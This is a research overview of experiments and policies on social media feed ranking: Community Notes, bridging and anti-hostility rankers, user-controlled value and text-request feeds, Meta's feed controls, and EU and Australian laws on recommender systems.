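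Published notes can also disappear. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed more than 437,000 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. About 10% appeared publicly, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status. Notes attracted many more ratings once they became visible. Raters with views like the note writer's tended to support the note and those with opposing views tended to vote it down, so displaying a note reduced the agreement that had got it published.

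Some of these votes are organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and became visible after about three hours. The account behind the claim asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its channel on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful. The note disappeared about a day later, though the timing does not prove that the campaign removed it. The journalists found at least twenty similar requests from that channel and one other.

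### Five rankers in an election campaign

Community Notes adds information to a post without necessarily changing who sees it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the feed itself could reduce affective polarization. The experiment covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the November 2024 presidential election.

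Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first 50 or so posts in a feed to the researchers' server. The server could reorder the posts, remove some or add others, so the researchers did not need the platforms' help. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged after the same half-second delay. Each participant stayed with one ranker, or in the control group, throughout. The organisers chose two rankers themselves and picked three through a competition with expert judges.

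The organisers' own rankers used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. "Uprank Bridging" sorted posts and comments by their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted points for bad qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Here "manipulation" is the average of scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined category of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. "Toxicity" is the average of scores for general toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. Suppose a well-argued but insulting comment scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.4 for toxicity, and a polite one scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. The first ranker would put the insulting comment on top, by 0.7 to 0.6, while the second would put the polite one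 on top, by 0.525 to 0.25.

The "Diverse Approval" ranker was the closest to Community Notes. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. Posts qualified only if both scores were at least 3, so a post with scores of 3 and 3 qualified while one with 5 and 2 did not, despite its higher average. The ranker replaced posts about politics and social issues with qualifying ones, and added more qualifying posts if they made up less than 15% of the feed.

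"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, partly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a Democratic politician opposing reparations for slavery. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the total, and matched them to topics in the user's feed. A quarter of these posts came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones.

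The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
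| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| **All five** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **−0.37*** | **−0.20*** | **+0.32*** |

#### What happened to polarization

The researchers had decided in advance to pool the results from the five rankers, because each group alone was too small to detect such small effects reliably. The pooled result is therefore evidence about whether changing feeds can reduce polarization, but not about which change works best. The five rankers' effects on polarization were not statistically distinguishable from one another.

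The polarization index combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100 degrees, with how comfortable they would be having friends from each party. The average gap in warmth between the parties was about 40 degrees, and the rankers narrowed it by 1.5. That change narrowly missed the 5% significance level on its own. It equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization, which has averaged 0.6 degrees a year. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling warmer towards the other side and half from feeling cooler towards their own, though neither half was significant by itself.

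The study had about ten main outcomes, so some could look significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the fall in reported experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization would not. The estimate also combines surveys from just before the election and from January. Three of the rankers had been running for only about a month by the first survey, so the estimate partly reflects shorter exposure.

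Diverse Approval, the ranker based most directly on cross-party approval, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The two rankers with significant effects were based on tone and news. The experiment is therefore better evidence for changing political content in general than for strict bridging-based ranking.

#### Use and experience

Participants used each site for only a few minutes a day on their computers, so small changes in minutes were large in percentage terms. Use fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The averages that Stray and colleagues give for all five rankers are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankers alone. An unweighted average of the five rankers' results gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Diverse Approval, unlike the overall average, reduced use of X, by half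 a minute.

The experience score came from four questions about each platform, such as whether people had felt a meaningful connection with someone or seen something they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline in this score. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers suggest in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that news about the other side may be depressing, and add that they had little chance to test the rankers on users first.

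Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly. News knowledge did not either, even with Add News, although the test had only five headlines per survey. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

#### Who took part, and for how long

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the study. Of these, 3,739 completed the January survey. Dropout rates were similar across groups, and the researchers found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between them. Dropout therefore probably did not create the differences between groups, but it made the estimates less precise. The participants may also be unusual, since they were willing to keep a research extension in their browser and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way.

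The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phone feeds stayed the same. To qualify, participants had to say that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer. If the effect grew in proportion to exposure, also changing the phone feeds of someone at that minimum would roughly triple it, to a little under 0.1 SD.

### Removing hostility, with different results

The Facebook experiments of 2020 changed the order of posts or whose posts people saw, and found no effect on polarization. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025, did find an effect, perhaps because it moved posts up or down according to their content. The study used a browser extension to rerank the For You feeds of 1,256 people on X during the summer of 2024.

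A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, including support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, one group had hostile posts moved far down the feed for a week, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a separate test, another group saw about 11 extra hostile posts a day. Each test had its own control group.

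People who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Anger and sadness also fell in the first group and rose in the second while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no significant change in these emotions after the experiment. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly either. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but the 1.5 refers to the gap between feelings towards the two parties, and the 2.1 to warmth towards the other party alone.

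Hiding hostile posts altogether may worsen users' mental health. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week test of a filter on Facebook, X and Reddit with 664 people. The filter hid any post or comment that Perspective predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD and loneliness by 0.34 SD. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

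The filter also shortened the feed, so the researchers gave another group an extension that randomly hid a similar share of harmless posts. That had no effect on mental health. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities or organisations, and almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives, and that hiding them removes news of what friends are arguing about. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look.

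This is consistent with the better feelings in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Their reranking targeted a narrower kind of political hostility, lasted a week and left the posts further down the feed. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved posts without deleting them, and had no detectable effect on well-being after several months. Moving a hostile post down may therefore do less harm than hiding it, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

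### What people learn about each other and the world

Jason Burton and colleagues tested whether the ranking affects people's beliefs as well as their feelings. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs before and after reading feeds of three posts.

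The posts were chosen in one of five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they were expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs. The feed based on approval from the reader's own side, which Burton and colleagues call personalised engagement, produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated its posts as more "insightful".

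Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, while the ranking designed for accuracy made people's factual judgments more accurate than the random and engagement feeds did. A platform that wants both agreement and accuracy therefore has to measure them separately. An online study with three posts is very different from months of scrolling, and approval from one's own side is only part of what X or Facebook rewards.

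Feeds may also change people's ideas of what others consider acceptable. Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, so they controlled the ranking without an extension. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), 2,000 politically committed Americans each used one of three feeds for eight weeks in late 2024: one ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological one, and a new one that reduced the influence of politically extreme users.

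After the election, the engagement feed contained 23% more posts that were emotional, moralising or about political groups than the chronological one, and up to 79% more moral outrage. Its users became about 5 points less accurate at judging what others find acceptable in political discussion. They also perceived about 4.5 points more dislike of the other party, and enjoyed Bluesky less. The new feed contained less outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged other people's standards more accurately without enjoying Bluesky less. But it did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties.

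### Are the effects too small to matter?

A change of 0.03 SD is too small to notice in a single person. Stray and colleagues reply that a platform could apply the ranking to everyone and keep it running. Other interventions, such as a conversation or a video, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect usually fades, and organisers would have to reach each person separately.

Stray and colleagues also expect the effect to grow if a whole platform changed its ranking. People who became less polarised would share material that is less divisive, and their friends would then see it. Politicians and journalists would have a reason to write for the new ranking, as BuzzFeed and several political parties said they had for Facebook's. These predictions are reasonable, but an experiment that changes the ranking only for scattered individuals cannot test them. Writers might also learn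 to imitate the compassionate tone that a classifier scores highly without becoming any less partisan.

A company may still refuse if the new ranking drives users away. The mixed results on use suggest that the loss could be small, but they come from desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky choose feeds of this kind.

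### Should a platform try to change political feelings?

Stray and colleagues' rankers changed how voters felt about the parties during a presidential campaign. Even people who dislike polarization may not want a company to do that without asking. Some anger at a political party is also justified, and supporters who feel less warmly towards their own party could be less willing to campaign for it.

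The usual reply is that no ranking is politically neutral. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's engagement-based feed made some opinions more conservative, although the published formula doesn't mention politics. Reducing affective polarization is also a narrower aim than changing policy views, since people can oppose a party's programme without hating its voters. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans.

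This reply shows that platforms cannot avoid political effects, but not that they should aim for particular ones. Researchers also disagree about how much affective polarization harms democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some studies find little connection between affective polarization and support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Letting users choose their ranking, as Bluesky does, answers part of the objection, though the people who choose a calmer feed may need it least.

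### Does agreement reward bland posts?

A ranking that requires approval from both sides may favour posts that offend nobody and hold back true posts that one side does not want to hear. Community Notes adds to the pressure to avoid unpopular claims. If a note is classed as not helpful, X may count that against its author and the people who rated it helpful, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). In the 2022 version, a rater's votes counted only if at least 66% of their earlier valid ratings had matched the outcome. This rule keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also discourage people from defending a correct but unpopular note.

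Stray and colleagues reply that they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to "enforce consensus". Their Perspective rankers scored how people argue, so a strong but respectful disagreement could rank high. Challenging Stereotypes deliberately showed people posts that did not fit their expectations. The objection applies more strongly to Diverse Approval, which excluded any post that the model predicted either side would dislike.

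In practice, agreement across divides often coincides with accuracy. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on X about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But the study covered only one subject and cannot show how many accurate notes never appeared because one side rejected them.

### Who decides what counts as bridging?

All but one of Stray and colleagues' rankers relied on software to judge qualities such as compassion or appeal to an average Republican. The researchers did not systematically check the model that judged this political appeal. They planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly picked out long comments. They also removed classifiers for profanity, sexual content and flirtation from the ranker that penalised toxicity, because they flagged constructive comments too often.

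Errors like these can favour one group over another. A classifier that penalises moral outrage may treat someone protesting against an injustice like someone picking a fight, and a language model may misrepresent the average Democrat or Republican in ways that help one party. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing classifiers on people from different groups. Piccardi and colleagues report that their classifier agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But this only shows that the classifier applies the raters' definition of hostility, which may favour one side.

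Community Notes avoids this problem because people rate the notes, even though X has let AI programs write some of them since July 2025. Relying on people is also a large part of why it is slow. X's notes appear on average more than a day after the post, while Stray and colleagues' server could return a reranked feed in half a second.

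## Feeds ranked by what users say they want

A bridging ranker applies one idea of a good post to everybody. A platform can instead ask each user what their feed should contain, and use the answer to correct or replace what the system has inferred from their behaviour. YouTube's satisfaction surveys do some of this, but they cover only videos people have watched. Users who give instructions can also ask for things they have never come across.

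Instructions range from very specific to very general, and the most specific is a verdict on a single post. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced buttons for this, which Facebook now labels "Interested" and "Not interested". The system still has to infer the reason for each verdict. Someone who rejects a video of a toddler crying on a plane may be tired of toddlers, of air travel or of people who film strangers.

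Letting users choose topics removes some of the guesswork, but a topic does not specify a tone. A user may want political news without the insults. A description in the user's own words can cover both topic and tone. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". Users could also put weights on values, asking for more about caring for others and less about wealth, for example. These weights are more general than descriptions because the system would apply them to every post, whatever its subject.

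### Sorting posts by 19 values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed that users control by weighting values. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which lists 19, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

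A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system sorts the posts by

score(*i*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*i*) + … + *w*₁₉*s*₁₉(*i*)

where *s* is a rating and *w* is the user's weight. This is the usual weighted sum, except that ratings of values take the place of predicted clicks and replies, and the user chooses the weights instead of the company. Posts with equal scores stay in the platform's original order.

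In the invented example below, two users care about only two of the values, caring and achievement. The first wants more caring and less achievement, with weights of 1 and −0.5. The second wants more of both, but mainly achievement, with weights of 0.5 and 1.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | First user's score | Second user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a family after a fire | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
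| A promotion, with thanks to colleagues | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| A personal best in a marathon | 0 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| A weather map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second user sees the promotion first and the weather map last. For the first user, the weather map comes second, because a post that expresses neither value ranks above one that expresses an unwanted value.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the language model on 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. Its ratings differed from the people's average rating by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 points between a single person's ratings and the average of the others. The model is about as reliable as one human labeller, but an error of one point can change the order of the feed. If it rated the promotion 3 for caring instead of 2, the first user's score for that post would rise to 0.5, above the weather map.

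The scale also doesn't distinguish a post that contradicts a value from one that has nothing to do with it, since both get a 0. Someone who gives caring a weight of 1 will see more kind posts at the top, but that weight won't rank a post that sneers at kindness below an unrelated post, such as a weather map.

### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected about 270 posts from each person's For You feed. The researchers then showed each person two unlabelled feeds side by side, one with the top 20 posts in X's order and the other with the top 20 ranked by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants said which feed contained more of that value, and did this for four values.

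Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time. If people guess whenever they see no difference, they recognised the feed in about half of the comparisons and guessed right in half of the rest. When the value was caring, they chose correctly 90% of the time, but they did no better than chance with novelty or with avoiding upsetting others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's ranking had already selected posts for values like novelty, so sorting by them again changed little.

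In the second experiment, 250 people had a slider for each of 19 values and could watch their feed change as they moved them. Depending on their group, they could adjust between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then had to identify which feed of new posts was ranked by their own settings. People who had changed one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. Changing more than two made no significant further difference.

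The 47 people who could move every slider produced feeds whose order was almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. In X's order, the strongest values were pleasure and novelty. The users' settings raised values concerned with other people's welfare much more than those concerned with personal success.

These results show that people can see the effect of what they asked for. Each person took part in only one session, so the results don't establish whether people would enjoy such a feed or keep using it. The system could only reorder posts that X had already picked for engagement, so no slider setting could bring in a value that none of the collected posts expressed.

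### A written request as one more term in the score

Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec to avoid that last problem by letting a request affect which items the system finds in the first place. They keep the platform's ordinary score and add a term for the request *r*:

score(*u*, *i*, *r*) = ordinary score(*u*, *i*) + *w* × *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*)

Here *v* estimates how satisfied user *u* would be with item *i*, given the request. The ordinary score still covers everything the user did not think to mention. The platform sets *w*, or could let the user set it.

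The simplest way to find *v* would be to ask a language model about every item. On a platform with a billion videos, that would take a billion queries for each request. CTRL-Rec does most of the work in advance:

1. One language model writes thousands of varied film requests, drawing on the histories of real users of MovieLens, a film-rating site.
2. Another rates how well randomly chosen films fit each request. This produced 220,000 training examples.
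3. Two further models learn to turn requests and films into vectors, so that multiplying a request's vector by a film's vector gives roughly the language model's rating.

The system can calculate the film vectors in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one new vector and multiplies it by the stored ones, as matrix factorisation did to match Joe with *Titanic*. This takes little enough computation for the first, rough stage of recommendation.

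The shortcut loses some precision. For "Movies with a green ogre", CTRL-Rec returned two *Shrek* films, followed by three films without a green ogre: *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a social network for film fans, tried the method on recommendations drawn from their own ratings. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using written requests plus filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using only the filters.

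| | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Control over recommendations (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in "Interested" clicks. Carroll and colleagues conclude that written requests improved control and satisfaction without reducing engagement. The claim about engagement is weaker, because a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate fall, and clicking "Interested" is not the same as watching a film. The participants were also film enthusiasts, some of whom the researchers knew personally.

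The study also gives little guidance on how to balance requests against behaviour. Carroll and colleagues combined two rankings of the films, one by engagement and one by fit to the request, and gave the request ranking a weight of 0.995. They describe this as interpolating between the two, which suggests that the engagement ranking had a weight of 0.005. One place in the request ranking would then count as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. That may suit someone choosing a film for the evening, but a social media company would probably be reluctant to give engagement so little weight.

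### Wanting good sources and clicking on bad ones

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* tested how far stated and revealed preferences differ among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them based on how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts were low-quality, which here meant they came from untrustworthy, conspiratorial or highly partisan sources.

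People gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but did not engage with them significantly more. One participant recalled that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many similar ones.

The experiment cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had it and excluded the four who did not, leaving a final sample of 20. They counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that type of content one coin or none. Since an even split would be 1.25 coins per post, some of these people may have only mildly disliked such content. The one-minute timer and the instruction to react instinctively probably also encouraged impulsive choices.

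#### Curating for someone else

In the interviews, each participant chose one of three imagined users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants described what that person's feed should be like, then ranked or removed 15 posts. The researchers asked about an imagined user because people may try to look good when they describe their own feed.

The participants put trustworthy sources near the top. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trust as a reason, nine mentioned educational value, and only five mentioned entertainment. Many wanted a range of political views, and one placed Fox News next to CNN so that neither would dominate. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. Most participants also found their own version more satisfying than the engagement ranking, but that ranking was easy to beat because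 it used the posts' overall popularity and ignored the imagined user's tastes.

Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to hold people's attention. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable. A system that follows stated wishes therefore needs its own information about which sources are reliable, because users can want accuracy without being able to recognise it.

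### "Your Algorithm" on Instagram and Facebook

Meta now offers controls of this kind to the public. Instagram began testing a feature called Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. It extended the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users see a list of topics that Instagram has inferred from their activity, and they can add or remove topics.

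Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, explained in an essay that appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* how language models help users tell a feed what they want. Ranking systems have long stored posts as vectors, with similar posts close together, but people could not read those numbers. Language models can describe a cluster of posts in words, such as "men's fashion", which gives users something to edit. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was also working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of content.

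Facebook launched its version on October 13, 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can edit topics or type what they want into a chatbot. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Letting users give their reasons helps with the crying toddler problem. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can ask for more or less of a topic for one, three or seven days, according to *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News).

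Meta says it combines these instructions with existing signals, such as viewing and engagement, and that recommendations can change within the same session. But it has not published a formula for how much the instructions count (Postoria, *Facebook's Your Algorithm*, 2026).

The missing weight matters most when wishes and behaviour conflict. Suppose a user asks for woodworking videos but keeps watching celebrity gossip. A gossip clip has an ordinary score of 0.9 and does not match the request, while a woodworking clip has an ordinary score of 0.5 and matches it fully. If a full match adds 0.3 points, the gossip clip ranks higher, by 0.9 to 0.8. If it adds 0.5, the woodworking clip ranks higher, by 1.0 to 0.9. Each gossip clip the user watches may then raise the predictions for the next one, so a weight that was once large enough to put woodworking first may become too small.

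Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what platforms do when users' behaviour conflicts with what they say they want, and gives an example in which behaviour is clearly the worse guide. Someone reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness.

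### Few people use the controls

Hutchinson predicts that people won't use Your Algorithm, though this is an opinion, not a measurement. The prediction fits an estimate from Partnership on AI's workshop that only one or two percent of users ever adjust a control. Carroll and colleagues cite research that found controls often have little effect even when people use them. In Liu and colleagues' test, YouTube's "Not interested" button was an exception, but many people did not know it existed.

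One reply is that platforms have hidden the controls in menus. In June 2026 Mosseri showed prototypes that would let users open Your Algorithm by pulling down on the feed or swiping up on a Reel, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). A written request also achieves more for the effort than a button press, because it can apply to thousands of posts instead of one.

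Platforms could also use the requests that a minority of users write to predict what similar users would ask for, much as they already do with survey answers. This would reach everyone, but most people's "stated" preferences would again be guesses based on their behaviour.

### Answers can be aspirational

People may ask for the feed they think they ought to want. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users of social media preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may make people like algorithmic feeds.

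Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He has an interest in the matter, because Australia is considering whether to make platforms offer such a feed. If he is right about satisfaction, that is a bigger problem for relying on stated preferences than the fall in engagement, because satisfaction is also something people report. What users ask for in advance would conflict with what they say after trying it.

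The sliders in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' second experiment reflect what people want for themselves better than curating for someone else does, because people adjusted their own feeds and could see the resulting posts before settling on a weight. Their settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the values they had reported in the questionnaire. Some of that difference is noise, but people may also hold a value strongly without wanting to read about it.

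Someone who asks for history lectures and then watches gossip may really want help changing the habit, so the request isn't necessarily a mistake. A platform can let people test whether they want that help if requests take effect immediately, expire after a few days (as they do on Threads), and come with a visible setting for how strongly they count.

### Declared values can narrow a feed

A user who turns tradition down to −1 may stop seeing posts from people who care about it. The simulated feed of tweets that readers said they wanted became calmer mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest limits based on what other users see. For example, if at least 2% of posts express tradition in nine out of ten users' feeds, the system could apply that minimum to everyone. They also suggest adding posts that express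 opposing values but have broad appeal, as a bridging ranker would.

Such limits take back some of the control that the sliders gave users, so someone has to decide where to set them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest deciding this democratically. Engagement rankings also favour some values over others. X's feed, for example, favours pleasure and novelty, and Epstein and colleagues found that X tends to amplify posts that conflict with its users' values.

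The young adults who curated feeds for imagined users kept about as wide a mix of political sources as the engagement ranking did. The researchers had deliberately supplied a balanced set of posts, which made this easier. It may also have helped that the curators could see the whole feed and think about its balance, whereas readers in the tweet simulation judged tweets one at a time and rejected attacks on their own side. Users might therefore ask for more variety if a platform let them describe the mix they want, such as half local news and half science. CTRL-Rec cannot yet handle a request like that, because it scores each item separately.

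## Laws that set limits on what feeds may optimise

A company that offers feed controls voluntarily also decides how easy they are to find and how long a user's choice lasts. Lawmakers in the European Union, Australia and some US states have begun to take those decisions away from platforms. Most of their laws restrict what data a feed may use or which feed people see when they open an app, and some hold companies responsible for harm that the design causes, but none prescribes a ranking formula.

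### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU passed the Digital Services Act in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance, but they do not have to publish the weights. In the earlier example, the holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while the political argument has a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply. If a like is worth 1 and a reply 1.5, the photo ranks first, by 0.23 to 0.20. If a reply is worth 3, the argument ranks first, by 0.35 to 0.26. A platform could truthfully give the same explanation in both cases, that replies count for more than likes.

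Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement, but so can a ranking by general popularity. TikTok's version without personalisation shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. In a popularity ranking, the weighted sum loses its reference to the user:

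score(*i*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*i*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*i*) + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*i*)

When a user opts out of profiling, each *p* becomes the chance that an average viewer takes the action, while the weights can stay the same. Suppose a comment is worth 10 points, and 3% of all viewers comment on a video of a street fight but 0.5% comment on a crochet lesson. The fight scores 0.30 and the lesson 0.05. For a keen crocheter, the chances might be 0.5% for the fight and 10% for the lesson, so a personalised feed would score the fight 0.05 and the lesson 1.0, and put the lesson first. If the crocheter opts out of profiling, the feed still optimises comments but puts the fight first.

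Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act can affect what recommender systems are trained to optimise. At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and people's mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. However, each company makes the first assessment of its own services, and the law sets no numerical limit on any of these harms.

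#### TikTok and addictive design

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over addictive design. An early case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding in August 2024 without ruling on whether the programme had broken the law.

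In February 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings on TikTok's main app. It concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users, especially children. It also considered the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and suggested that TikTok introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings. Preliminary findings do not establish a breach, and the company can reply to them before the Commission makes a final decision. Only a final decision can impose a fine, which can be up to 6% of global turnover.

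#### A choice that does not last

The right to a feed without profiling has been hard to use. Regulators complained that platforms did not make opting out easy enough, according to Sizov (2026) in *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж* ("Australia has introduced new user-choice rules for social media algorithms"). In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make feeds without profiling easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

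### Australia: choosing the default

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act is meant to make such a choice last. It passed on November 25, 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

Under the plan the government announced in Albanese and Wells's *My feed, My Way*, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows only the friends and creators they follow. Some reports, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), described the plan as a switch to chronological feeds by default, which goes further than what the government announced.

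GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves their order open. A platform could therefore still sort posts from followed accounts by predicted replies rather than chronologically.

*Social media laws* (Rintoul) reports that the Greens and safety campaigners wanted recommendations to stay off unless a user turned them on. Most experts also thought that would have been better, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026).

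#### Who gets the choice, and when

The main duties start in late 2027, after a 12-month transition. The feed choice also depends on further rules. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) allowed the communications minister to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", but did not list the feed choice among them. The opposition Liberal Party objected that the law would not guarantee what the government had promised. According to GeekRadar, Parliament has given the minister the power to make these rules, and the government is consulting on which services they will cover and how the controls will work.

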